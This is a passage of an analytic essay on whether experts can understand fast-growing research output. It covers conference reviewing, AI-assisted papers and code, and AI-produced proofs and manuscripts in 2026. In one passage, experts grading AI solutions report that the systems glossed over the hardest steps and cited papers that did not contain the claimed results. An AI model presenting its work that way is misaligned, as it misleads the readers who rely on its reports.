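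Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where submissions have grown much faster than the number of papers in general. NeurIPS, one of the largest, gives its figures in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2024 total for ICLR, another of the largest, comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025). ICLR's 2026 total is less certain because it comes from *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, an online forum post by a user called root. FAccT (2026), a much smaller conference on fairness and accountability in computing, shows similar growth to NeurIPS.

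| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| ICLR | 7,243 (2024) | 19,797 (2026) | 65% |
| FAccT | 812 (2025) | 985 (2026) | 21% |

NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025. The chairs don't say how many reports each paper received, but ICLR in 2024 had about 28,000 reports for 7,243 submissions, or 3.9 each. At that rate, NeurIPS needed about 83,000 reports, or four per reviewer. NeurIPS's official fact sheet lists 21,921 reviewers, perhaps because it includes smaller tracks. With that count, the average would be 3.8 reports per reviewer.

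Four reports a year is a manageable load, but the chairs were more worried about who wrote them. Recruiting on this scale made it more likely that less experienced people would review or handle a paper, and even experienced reviewers struggled with topics that did not yet have an established community of experts. If only half of the reviewers were qualified to judge the papers they received, the qualified ones would have had to write eight reports each to produce all the reports.

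The same formula gives a much tighter margin for machine learning than for science as a whole. Assume that the NeurIPS reviewers represent the field's experts and have 150 hours each. Assume also that one author understands each paper and that two more experts need 50 hours each to read it. The 41,372 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 and ICLR in 2026 would then need 4.1 million hours, and the reviewers have 3.1 million, enough for 74 percent of the papers. But NeurIPS rejected about 16,000 papers, and authors often submit a rejected paper to the next conference. If half of those papers went to ICLR, the experts could understand about 93 percent of the distinct papers. The true figure could be well above or below this, because some reviewers aren't experts and many experts don't review. Machine learning is still a plausible example of a field near the limit of what its experts can understand.

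The conferences have responded mostly with new rules for reviewers and authors. NeurIPS now lets its chairs withhold reviews from authors who are late with their own reviews, and it rejects papers whose co-authors were grossly negligent as reviewers. There were 11 such cases in 2025. Because some reviewers had colluded, it also relied less on letting them bid for papers and more on automatic matching, which the chairs think introduced its own errors. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announced a trial for that year in which the people who supervise reviewers write a summary before authors reply. FAccT began asking authors to state how they used generative AI, and gave some of them a chance to revise and resubmit.

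The preprint server arXiv has no full peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues collected 1.2 million of its preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, an average of about 15,000 a month. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month and said that language models had made them easy to produce.

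These rules save reviewers' time or improve their reports. None of them adds experts.

### What language models did to papers

Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure how much scientists' output rises once they start using language models. They studied 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and used the differences in word choice to detect abstracts that a model had probably helped write. They treated an author's first such abstract as the point when that author started using a model, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had not started.

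Output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89 percent on bioRxiv. This fits the idea that the models save time for people writing in a second language.

The study can't establish that the models caused the whole increase. Someone entering a productive period has more chances to write a paper that the detector flags, so the start of "adoption" may only mark the start of that period. The data also predate reasoning models, so the effect could be larger now. The increase applies only to adopters. If a quarter of authors adopted and each wrote 36 percent more, total output would rise by 9 percent. Liang et al. (2025) estimate the extent of language-model editing at up to 22 percent for computer science papers and up to 9 percent for mathematics papers.

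The effect on reviewers may matter more than the number of papers. Among papers written without a language model, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with one, they were less likely. ICLR reviewers' scores in 2024 showed the same reversal. Reviewers and editors used to be able to treat good writing as a rough sign of careful work. Now they have to read further into a weak paper to recognize it, which in the formula reduces the hours available for study without increasing the number of results worth understanding.

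After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26 percent more often than before, relative to people who came through Google. They also found newer and less cited work. Better search could spread readers more evenly across the literature, which would raise the understood share without requiring more hours of reading.

### A company that doubled its code

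Review can be studied more closely in software, because companies record every change and who looked at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

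The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer before and after adoption with colleagues in the same months, is a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects. None of these figures comes from a randomized experiment, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers had to deal with the full volume of pull requests, whatever its cause.

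That volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote something fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

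These numbers allow a direct test of the formula. Output grew 3.1-fold, and capacity would have grown 1.5-fold if each reviewer had kept writing as many comments as before. The share of pull requests with a written comment should therefore have fallen from 39 percent to 39 × 1.5 / 3.1 = 19 percent, and it fell to 21 percent. The typical reviewer did keep commenting on about three pull requests a month. The total number of pull requests with comments rose by about two-thirds, so people did more careful reviewing than ever even as the share fell by nearly half. One company can't confirm a formula, but I know of nothing in the data that would explain such a close match if reviewers could easily take on more.

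Fewer human comments didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and gives little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain.

The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so it may be ahead of most others. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed AI use, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate fell below 30 percent only among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, whose rate was about 50 percent in early 2024. People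 seem to keep reviewing code when they use AI as an assistant, but to review less of it when they run many agents at once.

### New ideas in very large fields

Even with enough readers, a new result can go unread because everyone is reading something else. The sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans studied this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from the Web of Science. Within each of 241 subjects, they compared years when few papers were published with years when many were.

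In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received about 9 percent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 percent when it published 100,000. The share going to the bottom half fell from about 44 to 20 percent. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

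Chu and Evans suggest that when papers arrive too quickly, readers can't consider each one carefully, so they turn to well-known work. New ideas also compete with so many others that few gain attention gradually. If reading followed the same pattern as citation and each field averaged three readings per paper, a paper in the bottom half would get about 2.6 readings in the smaller field and 1.2 in the larger one. Most papers in the larger field would get far fewer than three readings, even though both fields had the same capacity to study each paper.

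Citations measure reading imperfectly, and people may ignore many papers in a large field because those papers add little. Fields also grow over time, so changes in search engines or citation habits could explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern is a reason to think the formula overestimates the understood share in the largest fields.

### Reviewing is not understanding

A shortage of reviewers does not show that the understood share is low, because the two can change independently. If every journal asked for one report instead of three, the shortage would disappear, but nobody would understand any more than before. An estimate that would improve after such a change measures publishing workload rather than understanding.

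A paper that nobody reviews usually still has an author who understands it, and a positive review doesn't show that the reviewer could explain the result. A computer scientist gives a good example in *Even more on AI and math*. The computer scientist's colleague Ryan O'Donnell used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve a problem the computer scientist had first posed in 2015. The proof was more than seven pages long. Both had the AI look for errors, including by checking many examples, and it found none.

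The author came to believe that the proof was correct but couldn't see the intuition behind it, despite working in that area. Eventually it seemed easier to prove the result from scratch. The new proof took two pages and gave a slightly stronger result. As a reviewer, the author could have approved the first proof in good conscience without understanding it. Understanding it took much longer and delayed other work, and the author doubts it would have been possible without years spent on related problems.

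### An old complaint

Scientists have complained for centuries of having too much to read, and science has survived despite predictions that nobody would be able to cope. Bastian and colleagues quote James Lind, who wrote in 1753 that he had to "remove a great deal of rubbish" before he could explain what was known about scurvy. Twenty years later, Andrew Duncan started a publication to summarize research for doctors. In 1994, Cindy Mulrow estimated that biomedical journals published more than two million articles a year, enough to make a stack 500 meters high, according to *Partially systematic thoughts on the history of systematic reviews*.

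I find this a persuasive answer to the claim that science is collapsing now. The totals for 2022 are also evidence against that claim. But science's survival doesn't prove that scientists understood most of what they published, and overlooking results has had serious consequences. One of the earliest systematic reviews, from 1974, found that radiotherapy after breast cancer surgery was associated with a higher risk of death. Doctors had not recognized this until someone combined the trials.

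The past also gives little guidance about much faster growth. The U.S. National Library of Medicine's index and its predecessors grew from 1,600 references in 1865 to nearly 10 million in 2006, or about 6 percent a year, and the number of people able to read them grew too. With papers growing by 6.6 percent a year and researchers by 4.4 percent, the ratio of capacity to output takes 33 years to halve, so scientists have time to found new specialties and write new textbooks. If machine output grows even 1.3-fold a year, the ratio halves in 3.2 years, less time than it takes to train a doctoral student.

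## Proofs too long for any one person

Mathematicians can list the parts of a very long proof and often name the people who mastered each one. Such proofs therefore test more directly whether experts can divide one large result among themselves and still understand it, which counts of papers and researchers can't show.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a set of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which according to Plus Magazine consist of 18 infinite families and 26 individual "sporadic" groups. Scientific American reports that the proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors.

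At one page an hour, which roughly fits Thurston's estimate for specialists, an expert with 200 hours a year would need 75 years to read 15,000 pages. The field of 100 experts in the earlier example has 15,000 study hours a year, so together they could read the whole proof once a year. A modest field therefore has enough hours, but whether the pieces fit together is less certain.

The authors' common plan was to suppose that the list was incomplete and study the smallest missing group. Every simple group inside it is smaller, so it must already be on the list, and mathematicians can use this to work out a lot about the missing group's structure. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that, apart from groups with a prime number of elements, every finite simple group has an even number of elements. Such a group contains symmetries that cancel out when applied twice, and the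 structure around these symmetries can take only certain forms. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step program for dealing with all these forms. A specialist could take one form, prove that it leads only to groups on the list, and publish a theorem that others could use after reading its statement.

Each specialist understood one or a few of these cases in depth, and knew the statements of the theorems they depended on but mostly not their proofs. Far fewer people, Gorenstein above all, understood how the cases together covered every possibility.

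In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but he had been misinformed about one case, the quasithin groups. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on it but never finished or published them. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Some specialists knew of the gap by the 1990s. But anyone who cited the classification as a finished theorem before 2004 was like E in Hardwig's example, who knows only that D knows p. In this case, though, nobody at the start of the chain had all the evidence.

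A smaller gap shows how a mistake can spread from one part of a proof to another. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied a case that earlier authors had left out because of a miscalculated property of one sporadic group. Anyone who used the wrong value could miss the case even if the rest of their reasoning was correct.

In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that it had translated the whole proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, and that independent experts are satisfied with its work. This is good evidence that more than 100 people can divide up a proof and get it right. It is less clear whether they collectively understood it in 1983, since Gorenstein announced a complete proof while one piece was still missing.

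Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began a shorter second proof in the early 1980s. The first volume appeared in 1994, and *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described the work as still part way through. By 2023 the team had published ten volumes and planned more. The finished version should run to about 5,000 pages. If study time fell in proportion to length, cutting 15,000 pages to 5,000 over 40 years would reduce study time by 2.7 percent a year. Even in the low-growth case, study time would have to fall by 20 percent a year for experts to keep up with machine output.

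The people who know the proof best are also growing old. Gorenstein died in 1992, and Aschbacher, Lyons and Solomon are in their late seventies or early eighties. The earlier calculation, in which three experts were enough to protect a result, assumed that they would leave independently, but most of those who know the whole plan of this proof belong to one generation. Younger mathematicians also have little career incentive to spend years learning the proof of a theorem everyone already accepts. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon have written a 350-page overview, which an expert could read in under two years at 200 hours a year. It would teach the reader how the parts fit together but not how to defend each one.

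### Proofs that people finished by computer

For three famous proofs, people devised the strategy and computers worked through cases that nobody reads.

The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Appel and Haken showed in 1976 that a smallest map needing five colors would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They also showed that if a map with one of these arrangements needed five colors, so would some smaller map, which means no smallest map can exist. A lecturer can explain this argument in a few minutes, but checking the arrangements took over a thousand hours of computer time. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a proof with only 633 arrangements in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, but both proofs still needed a computer.

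The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth suggested how to reduce it to a finite calculation. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. His strategy was to score each ball by the arrangement of the balls around it and show that no arrangement could score higher than the one in the pyramid. Computers ruled out thousands of candidate arrangements. After four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations.

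Hales then began a formal proof, which he and 21 co-authors finished in 2014. To prepare, he rewrote the argument as a book that the team could divide into parts. The referees had mostly been able to follow the strategy. Their remaining doubt was about the calculations, and the formal proof could remove that doubt without anyone having to read the calculations.

The third proof concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored red and blue so that no triple is all one color, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. They split the problem into about a million parts and had a program search each one, which produced a 200-terabyte proof. Reading it at 1,000 characters a minute would take about 1.7 million years of full-time work.

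People understand this search well, but nobody can say why the limit is 7,825. If the equation changed slightly, a person who understood the proof would still have to rerun the search to find the new limit. Understanding the proof therefore doesn't meet the part of Hills's test that requires drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

To count these results, we need a rule for cases that nobody has read. We could treat a large batch of cases as one piece if every case gets the same test and people understand why passing it is enough. By this rule, experts understand the proofs of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture reasonably well. They also understand why the search on Pythagorean triples proves its theorem, though they have learned little from it about the numbers themselves.

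### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI announced a solution on September 8, 2026, with a Lean proof.

Specialists had earlier work to start from. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng suggested, and that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper mathematicians and AI models working together. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on a program that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa started.

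A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported that the Lean code did not match OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) quotes no one who thinks the mismatch invalidates the result. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The mismatch between the paper and the code makes the work harder to divide. If one specialist studies half of the argument in the paper and another studies the other half in the code, each could understand their half perfectly, and the halves might still not form a proof. Experts who study only the paper may understand why the theorem holds, but the code does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Someone has to check that the paper and the code contain the same proof before assigning any parts.

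The original solution already has a successor. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, as Understanding AI reports.

### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the corresponding Millennium problem, mathematicians must show that the theory exists in a precise sense and that it predicts no massless particles. On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes the company as saying that its models wrote a proof in ordinary language by September 9 and that the Lean version was finished on October 16.

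OpenAI gave the material to five physicists (David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov), who said on November 10 that they were satisfied. According to Mint, they had checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages in ordinary language. It would be hard to find five better-qualified readers, so perhaps nobody understood the result, even though it had been verified.

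This proof also builds on earlier human work, the techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. His remark suggests that a plan existed but too few people were working on it. The same shortage would slow efforts to understand the proof now, because the experts who know Balaban's methods are best placed to study it.

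Woit disputes the claim that the proof settles half of the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem statement excludes proofs that show only that a limit exists, unless other methods establish the limit's properties. He says OpenAI's proof is of this kind and calls the company's claim "extremely misleading". Jaffe, one of the five reviewers, wrote the official statement with Witten, so the committee knew the rules. Still, Woit's objection is about what was proved, so experts have to read the theorem's formal statement to settle it.

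The committee first kept the 1,147 pages private but released them later in November after criticism. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* notes that the accompanying assessments mainly check that the text and the Lean code agree. By then, other groups had used AI agents to write similar explanations from the code, the first within hours of the code's release. A lack of written explanations was therefore not what kept people from understanding the proof.

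### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no conventional paper.

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence that the proof is correct, after several independent programs accepted it and two tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement. Even before then, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain", according to a news report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Hales's referees had needed four years to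 become that confident. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Understanding has come more slowly. The mathematician Daniel Litt thought that the proof was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge said that he guided Claude to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

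People do understand the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps:

1. Construct certain sums over prime numbers and show that they stay below a bound slightly larger than √x, for every x in arbitrarily late ranges from Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would force such a sum above the bound somewhere in those ranges.
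3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, to rule out zeros on the left as well.

The second and third steps use familiar kinds of analysis, but the bound in the first step is hard to prove. Its proof chains together about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For x = 1,000,000, that is about 1,000 lifts. The proof also draws on several other branches of number theory, and few people know all of them.

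Two explanations aimed at mathematicians stop short of proving this bound. Rubinstein (2026) wrote the 265-page guide *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but also leaves out the key arithmetic bound. A number theorist could learn from them why the bound implies the theorem, but to see why the bound holds would have to read the Lean code or much longer prose versions, which people had not fully reviewed by early December.

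### A rival draft without AI

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a more general version of the hypothesis. Conrad, Masullo's former adviser, had been reading it for months, and the two had planned about another year of work. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* describes a reminder on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

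Conrad told reporters that the approach was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo himself said the paper was not fit for submission. Nobody has shown that the strategy works, so it isn't a verified finding and can't count toward the understood share. Still, at least two people can explain what each part is meant to do, and a reader who gets stuck can write to Masullo. By contrast, programs have checked every step of the Riemann proof in Lean, but perhaps nobody can explain the hardest part.

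### What the older proofs had

The table compares what people had to work with in each case. The last column gives the time from the first announcement of a complete proof to December 2, 2026.

| Proof | Human plan | Parts people could divide | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Gorenstein's program | Hundreds of articles | 43 years |
| Four-color theorem | Appel and Haken's strategy | The list of arrangements and the test for each | 50 years |
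| Kepler conjecture | Hales's strategy, after Fejes Tóth | Text, programs and later a book | 28 years |
| Navier–Stokes | A closely related strategy | Unclear while paper and code differ | 12 weeks |
| Yang–Mills | Balaban's unfinished program | Text and code | 5 weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's initial direction | 14 components, identified afterward | 12 days |

The short times should not count against the new proofs, since nobody understood the whole classification within 12 days either. The new proofs also follow a human plan, at least partly, but most of their pieces have no author who understood them, which is a more lasting disadvantage. Every article in the classification had such an author, so the community had to learn how the pieces fit together but did not have to learn each piece from scratch.

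Formal proofs are easier to divide among specialists because Lean records exactly what each part assumes. A specialist can study the second step of the Riemann proof and safely take the bound from the first as given. The mathematicians who worked on the classification had no such protection against a miscalculated value or a case that someone had only promised to finish.

Suppose a specialist needed 200 hours to understand each of the 14 components, and three people had to understand each one. That would take 8,400 hours, or one year for 56 experts who each had 150 hours a year for study. Number theorists could probably manage this for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A hundred proofs of that size every year would need 5,600 such experts.

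### Whether simpler proofs will follow

Mathematicians have often simplified unreadable first proofs, and AI can now do some of this work very quickly. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two shorter versions of the Riemann proof with Claude and released them on November 25. The compact version has about 76,000 lines, 99.6 percent fewer than the original, and Rubinstein and others confirmed that it proves the same theorems. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 years of full-time reading. The compact version would take about 211 hours, which is close to the time one expert in the earlier examples has available in a year.

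Much of the original length had little to do with the mathematics. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged that the code contained many unnecessary developments, and that he had been joking when he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. This is another reason not to estimate study time from line counts. Sernau's team also made a version meant to be readable, and it has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the compact one, which suggests that the shortest proof is not the easiest to understand.

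Prose versions have a similar problem. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages that were written largely with AI and have not had a full independent review by people. They could help specialists work through the argument, but someone still has to read them.

This reply's strength also depends on how familiar the ideas are. Familiar ideas should be quicker to simplify, because experts can recognize them and skip what they know. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas people had already tried. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says the new proof seems at first glance to be completely different.

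Past attempts to simplify long proofs have had mixed results. Robertson and his colleagues cut the number of cases in the proof of the four-color theorem to a third of the original but could not eliminate them, and the second proof of the classification of finite simple groups is still unfinished after four decades. A readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems likely within a few years because so many people want one. At least five people or groups had rewritten or explained the first proof within 12 days. Less famous results won't necessarily get that much attention, even if their first proofs are just as hard to read.

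## The release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026

On October 6, 2026, six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Riemann proof quickly attracted people willing to explain it, but hundreds of results released together have to share a limited number of readers. An analyst can use the formula to estimate how much expert time the manuscripts require, then compare the estimate with what mathematicians had studied by early December.

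### What OpenAI published

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, one for each problem. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. The 372 families cover about 9 percent of the problems the model tried.

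OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and to have settled special cases of another 27 percent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

Reports give different numbers of manuscripts because OpenAI changed the repository on October 7, a day after the release. It removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which left 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). It also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

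The reports also differ on how many results had formal proofs in Lean. Most say about 42 percent of the main results did. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, put the number at 300 in Information Age (2026) a few days after the release. That is 42 percent of 719, so the percentage seems to count one main result per manuscript; 42 percent of the 372 families would be only 156. Quanta Magazine later wrote that about a third of the results in the original announcement came with formal proofs. OpenAI had promised to add more, which may explain the difference, so 300 is the best figure for the first week.

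On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The match should be easy to check for the best-known result, which concerns the zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The zeta result and a proof about the Hodge conjecture didn't follow the standard procedure and may have taken far more. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI didn't release computing times for individual problems. Without those times, nobody outside the company can check the three-hour average.

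### How long experts take to judge an AI proof

The best evidence on the labor involved comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) gave ten problems to four AI systems. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. The organizers recruited 30 experts, three per problem, and two or three of them graded each solution, mainly at a meeting at Harvard on June 4 and 5.

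If each expert worked eight hours a day, the experts spent a total of 480 hours at the meeting. The 39 solutions needed between 78 and 117 readings, so each reading took four to six hours, or 20 to 30 minutes a page for a full-length solution. A new manuscript would probably take longer per page, because grading continued until June 8, and most experts read several solutions to the same problem and had to learn the background only once.

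The experts were also judging the solutions, which can take much less time than learning to explain them. A common complaint was that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who wants to understand such a proof has to work out the missing steps, and the page count gives little idea of how long that will take.

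### An estimate in expert-years

A reasonable range for study time is half an hour to an hour a page. The higher figure is the one used earlier for the classification of finite simple groups. The average length of the manuscripts is harder to estimate. The main zeta paper has 199 pages, and a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem has 62. The table uses an average of 40 pages for the low case and 100 for the high case.

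The number of results could be as low as 372 or as high as 719. One family, about fluid flows that can carry out any computation, contains nine closely related manuscripts. Someone who understood one of them might need little time for the rest, which is a reason to count each family as one result. But some results take more study than their length suggests. One example is the claimed proof, related to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can tell for every equation of a certain kind whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other manuscripts from the same release, so a specialist defending it has to understand all three or depend on someone who understands the other two.

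As before, three people must understand each result, and nobody understands it when it appears.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Results to study | 372 | 719 |
| Hours per reader for each result | 20 | 100 |
| Readers per result | 3 | 3 |
| Hours of study | 22,320 | 215,700 |
| Share of time lost to coordination | 20% | 50% |
| Total expert hours | 27,900 | 431,400 |
| Full-time years (2,000 hours each) | 14 | 216 |

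The high estimate is about 15 times the low one. Manuscript length and reading speed account for a factor of five, so specialists could narrow the range most by timing themselves as they read a random sample of the manuscripts.

At three hours each, 372 results would have taken 1,116 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and 719 would have taken 2,157. People would therefore need 25 to 200 times as many hours to understand the results as the model needed to produce them. This ratio excludes the model's failed attempts. If it spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total was 12,000 hours and the ratio falls to between 2 and 36. OpenAI could also run many attempts at the same time, so the computing hours are a poor guide to how many days the work took.

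### Whether mathematicians had enough time

Whether experts can keep up depends on how many there are, which these ratios leave out. Suppose the release included results in 40 specialties, each with 200 people who could follow its new results, as in the number theory example. These 8,000 experts would have 1.6 million hours a year for new results. If they read nothing else, they could handle 57 such releases a year on the low estimate and between three and four on the high one. In the first eight weeks they would have had about 246,000 hours, enough for the whole release on the low estimate and 57 percent of it on the high one.

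Mathematicians therefore probably had the capacity to study a single release of this size. If output started at one such release a year and grew fivefold annually, the high rate for mathematics, it would exceed their capacity after about ten months on the high estimate and two and a half years on the low one.

Some specialties could run short of experts much sooner. On the high estimate, 200 experts can understand 67 manuscripts a year. If OpenAI's manuscripts were spread evenly, each specialty would receive 18, or about three months' work. A specialty that received 100 would need a year and a half.

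Recruiting suitable experts may be harder than getting enough hours of their time. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to get three experts for each of ten problems. Doing the same for 372 problems would mean filling 1,116 places.

### Matrix multiplication

Mathematicians studied a few of the results very quickly. One concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers (matrices). For tables with n rows, the number of steps grows roughly as n<sup>ω</sup>, and the best known upper limit for ω had been about 2.37. OpenAI's model lowered this limit to 9/4, or 2.25, by comparing the problem with multiplying polynomials. The proof does not provide an algorithm that anyone could run.

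OpenAI's proof covered matrices of complex numbers. By the next day, three people or groups had released Lean proofs for every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) lists these proofs and two later extensions, from October 12 and 14, and explains the method and its limits. On November 9, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues published *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), which gives a simplified proof that works over every field and avoids one of the main tools in the original.

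This looks like understanding by Hills's test, because people drew correct conclusions about similar cases. But some of them had help from language models. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* acknowledges using them both to understand OpenAI's proofs and to find the extensions, so an extension alone is weaker evidence of understanding than it would have been a few years ago. Finding out which tools a proof doesn't need, and explaining the shorter argument in a paper, is better evidence.

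### The zeta function

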